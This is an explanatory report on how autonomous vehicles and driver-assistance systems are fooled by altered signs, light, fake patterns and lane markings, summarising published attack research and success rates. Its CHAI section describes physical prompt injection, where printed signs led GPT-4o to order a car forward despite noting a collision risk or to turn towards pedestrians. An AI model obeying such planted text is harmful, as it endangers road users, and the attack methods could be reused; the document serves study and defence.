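# How autonomous vehicles should handle altered road signs and markings

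## How people and driving systems read the road

An autonomous vehicle approaches a street corner with a stop sign that is missing from its stored map, a detailed record of lanes, signs and crossings. A city crew may have put the sign up last week, and nobody has updated the map. A contractor may have forgotten to take it away when a detour ended, or a neighbour tired of speeding cars may have bought it online and bolted it to a post. The vehicle has a few seconds to either stop or drive on.

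Autonomous vehicles depend on signs, lane lines, signals and cones that were designed for human eyes. People alter these objects to attack vehicles, play tricks, protest or make a street safer, and the objects also deteriorate when they are not maintained. Some changes make software misread a sign that people still read correctly. A stop sign put up by a neighbour poses a different problem, because everyone reads it correctly but no public authority approved it.

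### What signs and markings do for a human driver

The national standard for American roads is the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (*MUTCD*, 2023). The current text is the first revision of that edition (2025). A traffic control device is any sign, signal, marking or cone that regulates, warns or guides traffic. It is official only if a public authority placed or authorised it. Kerbs, traffic islands and speed humps fall outside the agency's definition, although they also change how people drive.

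Drivers rely mainly on uniformity to read the road. A stop sign looks the same and means the same from one town to the next, so drivers recognise it quickly and react sooner. Uniform markings also help at closer range, where a stop line, the solid white bar across a lane, shows drivers where to stop. FHWA also advises that a traffic control device should fulfil a need, command attention, convey a clear and simple meaning, command respect, and leave enough time to respond. The neighbour's sign arguably meets all five criteria, which is part of the difficulty.

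On a familiar road, human drivers rely on memory instead of reading every sign afresh, and memory, like a stored map, can be out of date. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox tracked people's eye movements as they drove the same simulated route repeatedly. Glances at the signs grew shorter as the route grew familiar. For the final drive, Martens and Fox changed one intersection so that drivers who had always had priority now had to yield. The drivers glanced at the new sign, but only two of the 12 responded to it. That is a small sample in a low-cost simulator, but *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations In Driving*, which covers a series of such studies with 250 experienced drivers, also reports that some people looked straight at a changed sign and did nothing. A commuter who has crossed the corner with the new stop sign every day for ten years might well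 drive through without stopping.

FHWA now counts driving automation systems among the operators for whom a traffic control device may be intended. *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (Caltrans, 2026), California's version of the relevant chapter, lists a sign's location, condition, design, uniformity and consistent application by authorities as factors that affect how well these systems can find and read it.

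### From the sign to the brake

*Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), a patent held by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes almost exactly the scene at the corner. Waymo's present software may well differ from the patented design, but few public documents trace a vehicle's response to a single unexpected sign from detection to braking.

A driving system starts with images from its cameras. A neural network searches each image for objects that look like signs (detection), then assigns each one a type, such as stop, yield or a 25 mph limit (classification). Software that does both is called traffic sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides current detectors into one-stage designs, valued for speed, and two-stage designs, valued for accuracy.

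Other sensors supply information that a camera lacks. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read the signs, lidar (a laser scanner) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. An earlier Waymo post, *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021), describes a case from San Francisco in which a camera detects a stop sign and lidar helps to work out whether it is only a reflection in a shop window. This is an example of corroboration, which is independent evidence that a sign or marking is genuine. It can come from another sensor, the stored map or a road authority's record. Lidar provides rather little corroboration here, because it can establish that a solid plate stands on the corner but not whether the city or a neighbour put it there.

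In the design of Silver and colleagues, the software next compares the sign's coordinates with those of signs on the stored map, then checks whether its apparent size and angle are right for the vehicle's position. If everything matches, the software treats the sign as permanent and takes the details from the map. At the corner nothing matches, but that alone is not conclusive, because maps go out of date. Waymo (2020) described maps that hold speed limits, lane lines and signal positions, but acknowledged that its vehicles come across closures and construction zones that the map does not show. More recently, Waymo has described the map as one more input beside the sensors, and has given a temporary stop sign as an example of what the onboard computer must handle on its own.

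Silver and colleagues therefore have the software check the sign's height, size and orientation, its distance from the lane and the road edge, and whether a person, a school bus or traffic cones are nearby. A large sign high on a post, a few metres from the lane, is probably a permanent stop sign that applies to the vehicle. A small sign held up in the lane beside a person probably belongs to a crossing guard or a construction worker. An upside-down sign is most likely a handheld one that nobody is using. The inventors base the thresholds for these checks on what a human driver would notice and stop for.

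All of these checks test whether the sign applies to the vehicle but not who put it up, so a full-size sign that the neighbour bought and mounted at the usual height would pass every one.

The same design also covers the reverse case. If the map shows a stop sign that the sensors don't detect, the vehicle may respond as though the sign were there. This helps prevent missed stops when a sign has been stolen or is hidden by overgrown branches. However, where the city has lawfully removed a sign, the vehicle may stop unnecessarily until somebody updates the map.

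The vehicle then plans its response. At an intersection it follows the ordinary rules, such as waiting its turn at a four-way stop. Beside a crosswalk it may have to wait until the pedestrians have gone, and if someone is holding a sign in the lane, it waits until the sign has left the lane. The planner turns the chosen response into a trajectory, which the control software turns into braking and steering. Waymo adds a separate validation layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The traffic-law check presumably depends on the vehicle correctly identifying which signs are in force, so it is more likely to catch a planner ignoring a stop sign than a camera system failing to detect one.

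When the software cannot resolve what it has detected, it may request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle. It may instead seek a minimal risk condition, a stable state for a vehicle that cannot continue, usually stopped in a safe place.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Much of the public discussion confuses driver assistance with self-driving. Driver assistance steers, brakes or reads signs while a human driver stays responsible. It includes the traffic sign recognition in ordinary cars, which is common. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the driver's role when using driver assistance as "You drive, you monitor." Its public guidance also states that no vehicle on sale in the country is self-driving.

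An automated driving system does the whole driving task without a human watching, as in a robotaxi. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the numbered levels of automation, uses the term slightly more broadly. It includes Levels 3 to 5, and at Level 3 a driver still has to be available to take over.

When driver assistance misses a stop sign, an icon fails to appear on the dashboard, and the human driver can still see the sign. A robotaxi has no human driver, but it usually has lidar and a stored map, which ordinary cars lack. Results from one kind of vehicle are therefore weak evidence about the other, whether the result is a test in which stickers defeat a production car's sign display or a robotaxi's good record.

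### Separate modules or one model

The path from camera to brake described above is modular, with separate software for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) gives the standard criticisms of this design, chiefly that errors accumulate from one module to the next and that it handles rare situations poorly. For example, if perception outputs a 45 mph limit where a stop sign stands, a planner that works only from that output cannot check it against the camera image.

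End-to-end systems replace separate stages with a single neural network that maps sensor data to actions or planned trajectories, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. Some newer versions use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which can describe a scene in words and propose what to do. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents a Waymo research model called EMMA that takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion, and outputs the points the vehicle should travel through next.

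A model with broad knowledge of the world might recognise that a stop sign is lying in the back of a pickup truck, or that somebody made it from cardboard. But a network that turns images directly into a trajectory doesn't have to produce the label "stop sign", and without a label there is nothing obvious to compare with the map. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* similarly criticises end-to-end systems without language for giving engineers no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Adding language helps only to the extent that the model's words match what determined its choice.

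Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building them, while Waymo's Thirumalai told the outlet that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and the gap may be narrower than the argument suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's system as a hybrid, with a fast module that breaks the scene into individual objects and a vision-language model that considers the scene as a whole. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are clear, where the language model can prompt a change of route. Waymo says such models are too slow for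 real-time control and weak at judging space, so they supply hints. At the corner, the fast module would find the stop sign on its post, and the slower model might notice nearby roadworks that would explain it.

### Sorting the changes

The cases a vehicle may meet differ in whether people can see that something is wrong, whether the change calls for more caution or less, and who made the change and why.

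An adversarial alteration is a change designed to make a machine misread a sign or marking that people still read correctly. People may notice the change without recognising the danger. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017) describes stickers on a stop sign that resemble vandalism or street art, so a casual observer would think little of them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes changes to speed limit signs that were tailored to be less noticeable. A false sign or marking is an unauthorised device that people and machines both read as real, and nothing about it looks wrong. A vehicle can look for evidence of an adversarial alteration because that evidence is in the image. Stickers that cause a classifier to output the wrong sign type are still visible to the camera, and other software can compare the sign's face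 with that of a clean stop sign.

The vehicle can determine a sign's effect on caution even more easily, by planning its route through the corner with and without the unexpected stop sign and comparing the plans. If it stops in the first plan and crosses at 25 mph in the second, the new sign adds caution, whereas a bag over an existing stop sign removes it. Adding caution is usually the less serious mistake, but it still carries risk. Wang and colleagues include unexpected emergency braking among the hazards of attacks on sign recognition.

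An altered sign or marking usually shows no trace of who changed it or why. The change may be an attack, a prank, a protest, an attempt to improve safety, or neglect, as when nobody repaints a worn lane line. It may also be a resident-made marking, which local people put down without authorisation, usually to make a street safer. If a city crew, a prankster and a worried neighbour each bolted an identical stop sign to an identical post, a vehicle's camera would record the same image each time. Occasionally there is a clue, such as a crew still working beside its truck, but the lack of one proves little, because FHWA allows contractors and utility companies to install temporary devices once they have the proper authority. A vehicle would need outside information to obey well-meant signs and ignore malicious ones.

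### Two kinds of error

A vehicle can misjudge a traffic control device in two ways. False acceptance is treating an unauthorised or misread device as valid, such as obeying a stop sign that a neighbour put up. False rejection is ignoring a genuine device, such as driving through a stop sign that the city put up. A single alteration can cause both errors, since software that reads a stop sign as a speed limit has missed a real instruction and accepted one that does not exist.

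Software that requires more evidence before obeying a sign tends to obey fewer fake signs but ignore more real ones. A vehicle that obeys only mapped signs, for example, will never obey a fake sign put up by a neighbour, but it will also ignore every new sign the city installs until the map is updated.

Wang and colleagues found that many of the sign recognition systems they examined in production cars appear to keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make such a system register a false sign, but has to succeed at every moment when a detection could occur to hide a genuine one.

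Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the camera gets *n* looks at a sign, detects a genuine one with probability *p* at each look, and mistakes a crude fake for a real sign with probability *q*. If the looks are independent and one detection is enough to accept the sign, the chance of false rejection is (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the chance of false acceptance is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With ten looks, *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.2, the system misses a genuine sign about six times in a million and accepts the fake 89% of the time. If the system instead requires five detections out of ten, false acceptance drops to about 3% and false rejection rises to about 5%. Real looks are not independent, because successive images of one sign resemble each other, so the actual changes would be smaller but in the same direction.

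Such tuning does not help with the neighbour's sign. A camera cannot distinguish it from the city's sign, so *q* equals *p*, and any threshold accepts both equally often. Only corroborating evidence that differs between the two signs, such as a road authority's record of what it has installed, could reduce both errors at once.

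## Altered signs tested on models and real vehicles

Since 2017, researchers have altered signs and measured how often software misreads them. They first tested small classifiers running on a computer, and have since tested the sign displays in commercially sold cars. Attacks that hide a sign from the software have mostly failed on those cars, but a recent attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there worked almost every time.

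### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as a speed limit sign. Earlier adversarial images differed from the originals by amounts too small to see. Changes that small often fail to fool a classifier on the road, because a camera may not register them and the sign looks different in every frame as the car approaches.

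The researchers therefore searched for one pattern that would work across many views. Leaving out a term for printing errors, the search looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

Here xᵢ is one image of the sign, from a collection that covers different distances, angles and lighting. Tᵢ warps the pattern to match that view, f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. E averages J over the views, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly. M confines the pattern to part of the sign's face, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises conspicuous changes.

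Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. Abstract stickers made a classifier for American signs output a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions, and graffiti-like stickers did so from 10. Stickers designed for a classifier of German signs produced the intended wrong limit from 12. They then mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the altered stop sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the German one.

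The graffiti version failed to fool the model from five positions, four of them only 5 feet from the sign. A moving car that first recognised a stop sign at that distance would almost certainly run it.

All these tests targeted small classifiers rather than cars, so no vehicle braked or steered in response to their output. The American classifier had four layers, covered 17 types of sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The search needed full access to the classifier's internals. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could get nearly the same access by reverse engineering a vehicle, but left attacks without such access as an open question.

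The researchers had also cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the classifier never had to find it. With a rougher automatic crop, the abstract stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. These figures are arguably more relevant, since any wrong label means a missed stop sign.

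The need to find the sign in an image was an obstacle to these attacks, at least for a while. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), used data that the sticker researchers had shared and reached the conclusion in its title. But Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to the YOLO detector. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, describe another attack, ShapeShifter, that made a two-stage detector consistently mistake altered stop signs for other objects.

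Small classifiers need few resources and are convenient, and researchers still use them. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a new sign attack designed on a classifier of German signs and reports physical tests using altered signs printed on A4 paper. Such a result can show that one attack beats another on the same classifier, but it provides very little evidence about how a car would respond.

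### A production car on a test track

In 2018, a project called DARTS tested altered signs in conditions closer to those of a real car. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Sitawarin and colleagues printed the signs at full size and fooled a classifier with video taken from the viewpoint of a car's front camera, though the classifier was still their own.

Morgulis and three colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics company, then built on DARTS to attack the sign recognition system in a production car. They could see only the system's final output, which they recorded from the car's internal network. They designed altered speed limit signs to fool their own classifier and relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one classifier to fool others. They first estimated that fewer than 5% of the signs would transfer.

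The team screened about 1,500 designs against a second classifier, kept the hundred or so that fooled it from more than 90% of viewing angles, and chose by hand which of those to print. They put the printed signs up among unaltered ones on a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

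The 40% is a share of designs that had already passed a demanding screen, and the rate among all 1,500 would presumably have been much lower. It also depends on the definition of success. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* counts signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute as successes. It counts an attack as a failure if the car showed no reaction, because ignoring an adversarial sign is a valid defence. But if the altered sign is the only one giving the limit on that road, ignoring it is a false rejection, and a driver relying on the display gets no limit.

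The consistency from lap to lap is probably more worrying than the 40%, because an attacker can discard the signs that fail and use one that works every time. That sign could affect every passing car that runs the same software.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

A test on one unnamed car cannot show whether the problem is common. Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not say which four they used. One car could display only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

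The researchers chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, because each had already fooled models other than the one it was designed on. One was a later version of the 2017 stickers. They rebuilt each attack using two different detectors as stand-ins for the cars' unknown software. With five pairings of car and sign type, this gave 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun.

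All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for the same attacks transferred from one model to another.

Both successful attacks were against stop signs and on the same car, the one that could also display speed limits. That car still read altered speed limit signs correctly. The two attacks used different methods and different stand-in detectors, and each failed when the researchers kept the method but swapped the detector. A third method, whose inventors had reported success against a production car, failed on all four cars. An attack evidently has to suit the particular software and sign, so success with one combination did not reliably predict success with another.

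Manufacturers don't publish their recognition software, so explanations are partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues suggest that makers may tune detection separately for each type of sign, set it to avoid false alarms, or still be using older networks because cars take long to develop. Tuning against false alarms would fit the trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection. If the vulnerable car required strong evidence before displaying a stop sign, a sticker would have to remove less of that evidence to make the sign disappear.

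The test used only three runs per combination, so it could easily miss an attack that works one time in ten. The researchers estimate that their results cover about a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. They also told the manufacturers their findings, so the vulnerable car's software may have changed since.

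### What a car remembers

The memory for signs that Wang and colleagues found in production cars may explain part of the gap between models and cars. With each car parked, they displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign on every run, and the fourth never did. By comparison, ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

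Such memory makes it harder for an attack to hide a real sign but easier to create a false one. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the car has five separate chances to store a sign as it approaches. The attack has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of hiding a real sign throughout the approach, and about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of making the car store a false sign at least once.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks on this basis, using the detectors each attack was designed to fool. The rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% when averaged over individual images to 6.6%, 45% and 5.2% over a whole approach.

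Memory cannot explain all the results from the roof, though. The stickers fooled only one car, which remembers signs, so they must have kept the stop sign from registering during the entire approach. The car without this memory was never fooled, so something else must have made the stickers fail.

The recalculated rates may also understate the danger to a vehicle that brakes for signs by itself, because an attack counts as a failure in them if the car recognises the sign at any moment before passing it. In the researchers' measurements, the updated 2017 stickers hid a stop sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of images between 5 and 10 metres. A car that first detects the sign within 10 metres can still show it on the dashboard, but at 35 mph it cannot stop at the line, because it needs roughly 17 metres even under hard braking on a dry road.

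The low speed of the rooftop test matters for a similar reason. A car starting 50 metres away takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph and about three seconds at 35 mph. At the lower speed, the software has many more chances to recognise and store the sign, so stickers that failed on the roof might work somewhat better on a street.

### Patterns that only a machine reads as a sign

If a car needs to see a sign only once, an attacker may do better to make it detect a sign that isn't there than to alter a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the four-car study, describes patterns made with an image generator. People see a logo or graffiti, but recognition software classifies the pattern as a stop sign or a speed limit. The patterns need not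 be anywhere near a real sign. They are closely related to adversarial alterations, but the attacker has altered no traffic control device, and a driver would see no sign to obey or ignore.

The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles, lighting and types of sign. Against the sign recognition of two production car brands, the success rate was 97%, compared with 6.67% for hiding attacks. The cars and methods differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, but the difference is in the direction expected from memory.

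Patterns that people do not recognise as signs are hard to make. When Ma and colleagues showed participants patterns from an earlier method, 68% identified them as ordinary traffic signs, because the patterns still contained readable parts such as the word on a stop sign. Such an image is closer to a false sign, and a human driver might stop for it too.

The researchers also ran a simulation to find out whether a misreading would change how a vehicle drives, which most sign research does not test. Their patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, and the earlier attacks never did. However, the vehicle was simulated, and the 97% figure for real cars measures only the output of their sign recognition. Ma and colleagues also point out that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

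### Attacks with light

An attacker can also change how a sign looks to a camera by lighting it differently. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) sorts such attacks into infrared spots, laser lines, artificial shadows and projected images. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Another group caused misreadings with shadows. Trees and lamp posts also cast shadows on signs, but an attacker chooses a shadow's shape and position to cause errors.

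Several of these methods exploit differences between cameras and human eyes. In their survey, Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, which uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker leaves coloured stripes across the picture, but a person at the roadside doesn't notice it. They also describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but cause errors when a car's headlights strike them at night.

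*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses light that most camera sensors pick up but people cannot see. Its tests included driving a camera past an altered sign at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away. In measurements from fixed positions, the attack succeeded less often at some longer distances and steeper angles. In *ITPATCH* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues put fluorescent marks, visible only under ultraviolet light, on signs and report a success rate of 98.31% in low light. The low light matters because daylight tends to wash out a weak light source.

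The four-car study tested only stickers, so it doesn't show how production cars would respond to light. Even if light attacks transfer to those cars as poorly as stickers did, they are harder to detect afterwards, because an attacker can turn the light on for one passing car and then off again. A road crew inspecting the sign the next day might find nothing wrong, and the vehicle's camera footage could be the only evidence.

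### Signs that give written commands

The attacks described so far exploit software that sorts signs into fixed categories. Vision-language models can also read any words in the scene, and *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would follow short, legible instructions on signs, such as to proceed or turn left. The researchers call this attack command hijacking. It is a physical form of prompt injection, in which text that a model encounters during a task changes what the model does.

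An automated search tried different wordings and appearances and kept what worked across a whole set of images. It relied on the models' answers and did not need access to their internals. The wording had more influence than the colours, although both helped.

The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that gives a vision-language model six camera views from around a vehicle, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and ends with an action such as braking or turning. The researchers digitally inserted the signs into photographs from a public driving dataset. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 81.8% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same on photographs not used in the search. With InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, the rate was 54.7%, and 51% on new photographs.

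Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and placed them in front of a miniature robotic car. A second miniature car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model told the car to proceed. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the attacker's action, with and without the sign.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
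| DriveLM, new photographs | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, new photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 92.5% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Miniature car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

On the DriveLM photographs, InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's action a third of the time even without the sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Both figures are uncertain by about 15 points either way. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, the model that is better at reading genuine roadworks notices is also more vulnerable to malicious ones. Two models are too few to establish this as a rule, and both date from 2024.

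In two cases, GPT-4o's written explanations show that it detected a hazard but followed the sign anyway, so better perception alone would not have helped. In the test with the miniature car, it described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. In a DriveLM scene with pedestrians crossing, a sign led it to choose a left turn that would have endangered them. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so some bystanders might not understand the instructions on a sign.

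The DriveLM result comes from still photographs, so it does not show what the model would do after a bad choice. A real vehicle that began to move towards pedestrians would get new images a fraction of a second later, and the model might correct itself or repeat the error. Signs pasted into a photograph also avoid glare, dirt and motion blur. The miniature car tests partly address this, since the researchers used paper signs and varied the lighting and position. But they scored the commands the model gave for photographs from the car's camera, so the percentages measure how often it gave bad commands, not how often the car collided with something.

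Neither test included an independent safety check that could override the command. In the miniature setup, a solid object stood in the car's path, and even a simple distance sensor could have detected it. The models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness, but they did not test this. Blocking all written instructions would be a poor remedy, because a vehicle has to respond to a flagger holding up a sign at roadworks.

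The risk that these experiments measured is greater for vehicles whose language model has more control. In DriveLM, the model chooses the action. Waymo says its language model only supplies hints, so a false command might be more likely to cause an unnecessary detour than a collision.

### How far the results apply to a robotaxi

None of these experiments used a robotaxi. The production cars had driver assistance systems and probably recognized signs by camera alone. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine camera recognition with other sources, and no map could have included the signs that the researchers temporarily placed on a roof.

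A robotaxi's cameras could still produce the same errors. Lidar cannot confirm the wording on an ordinary printed sign, so it would help little against stickers or projected light. It might help more against a pattern on a billboard or the back of a van, because the size, height or position would be wrong for a stop sign.

Having several sensors does not rule out a coordinated attack either. Gupta and Passerone describe research that fooled systems combining cameras and lidar by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera images. The researchers tested the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that fuse data from both sensors. That work concerns objects on the road and does not show that the same method can change a sign.

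The stored map probably makes the largest difference. If stickers hide a stop sign that is already on the map, a vehicle built like the one in Waymo's patent can stop anyway. If an altered speed limit sign reads 80 where the map has 30, the vehicle at least has a second value to check the sign against, which a car relying on its camera lacks. Hiding attacks have a low success rate on production cars and are therefore likely to succeed even less often against a robotaxi on a well-mapped street, although none of this research has measured it.

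The map gives no such help with a sign that is newer than the map. Suppose the city did put up the stop sign at the corner last week, and somebody has since covered part of it with stickers that fool the robotaxi's software. The map shows no sign there, the lidar detects a plate on a post, and the camera system reports a speed limit or nothing. The reverse problem occurs when the software misreads some other pattern as a stop sign. A vehicle that stops for new signs missing from its map would have to stop for that pattern too, unless another check rules it out.

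## Altered lane markings and road surfaces

A car may need to register a stop sign only once, but it follows lane lines the whole time it is moving, so a misread line can pull it steadily sideways. Researchers presented two attacks of this kind at the USENIX Security conference. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) misled a Tesla Model S with barely noticeable markings on the road. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) used patches that look like road dirt to cause collisions, though no real car drove over the patches. Both attacks targeted driver assistance software that is now more than six years old.

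### From painted lines to a steering path

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane. As Sato and colleagues describe it, a neural network finds the lane lines in images from the front camera, and the software fits a curve to each line. The software then plots a path, typically halfway between the two curves, and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. It turns the wheels towards that angle gradually, limiting the size of each adjustment to keep the car stable.

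Sato and colleagues studied OpenPilot, an open-source system that drivers can add to more than 80 car models. It checks a new image for lane lines 20 times a second and adjusts the steering 100 times a second. The steering angle can change by at most 1.25° before the next image arrives, which at 45 mph moves the car about 0.3 mm sideways, so one bad image does almost no harm.

An error has to persist through many camera images to push a car out of its lane, and each movement of the car changes the next image. If the software places the lane too far left, the car steers left and the camera captures the road from a new position. In normal driving this feedback keeps the car centred, because the lines appear off-centre when the car drifts and the software steers back. A pattern on the road that misleads the software from only one viewpoint soon stops working. If it keeps working as the view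 changes, the small errors add up, and one clear view of the lines is not enough to re-centre the car.

### Drift and reaction time

A simple model of a car's motion shows how little steering error it takes. If a car starts in the middle of a straight lane and its front wheels stay turned by a small angle δ, its sideways drift after *t* seconds is roughly

y ≈ (v² · tan δ / 2L) · t²

where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. Suppose *L* is 2.7 metres and the error is 0.1°, which is about 1.5° at the steering wheel of a typical car. The table uses the speeds and lane widths from Sato and colleagues' simulations, and their figures for how far a Toyota RAV4 can drift before it touches the line.

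| Road | Speed | Lane width | Room to drift | Time to reach the line | Drift after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 65 mph | 3.6 m | 0.735 m | 1.6 s | 1.7 m |
| Local road | 45 mph | 2.7 m | 0.285 m | 1.5 s | 0.8 m |

Sato and colleagues allow the driver 2.5 seconds to react, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers. On both roads the car reaches the line about a second before that. On the highway it is also moving sideways at about 1.4 metres per second when the driver takes over, so it will drift further before it straightens. Any constant error above about 0.04° would take it to the line within those 2.5 seconds.

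The 2.5-second figure is probably too short. It is the time a driver takes to brake in ordinary driving, and other official guidance uses three seconds. Sato and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. However, lane centering normally corrects a small error almost at once, so the calculation applies only while the software keeps misplacing the lane.

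### Stickers at a crossroads

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attempts to make a Model S miss a real lane line and see a false one. The lab hid a real line, but only with patches that a driver would probably notice. It suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained Autopilot's neural network on many broken and partly covered ones.

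Creating a line was much easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and headed into the oncoming lane. Attacks on signs showed the same imbalance, but for lane lines the likely cause is training rather than memory. A network trained to complete faint, broken lines may also complete a line from a few stickers.

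Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the car steered using only camera-based lane recognition, although it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. The lab did not report the car's speed or how far it strayed in this test, but Jing and colleagues, some of whom worked at the lab, later did. At a crossroads, a Model S averaging more than 40 km/h followed a false line 5.1 metres sideways, more than two and a half times its own width. It then continued in the oncoming lane with nobody touching the controls.

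Jing and colleagues used the same model of car and the same 2018 software as the earlier report, so their result does not independently confirm it. They also describe a single filmed drive, which gives no success rate. They tested the lane detector alone more broadly, using images of five scenes, including an underground garage and a dirty corner. They found markings that produced a false line every time, with the strongest effect on clean ground. They concluded that the detector was too sensitive because it accepted markings that a driver would hardly notice.

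### Patches that look like dirt

A crossroads has no real lane lines that conflict with a false one. Sato and colleagues instead attacked OpenPilot on roads with clear lane lines, where lane centering is designed to work. Their patches left the real lines visible and added grey and white stains like those on an ordinary road repair. They predicted how the car would respond to each camera image and what the next image would show, so that the attack would keep working as the car moved.

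The researchers tested the patches on 40 ten-second recordings of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to pull the car both left and right. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. However, the researchers inserted the patches into the recorded images and calculated the car's path, so no car drove over a real patch. The patches were also large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. When the length was cut to 12 metres, the success rate fell to 66%.

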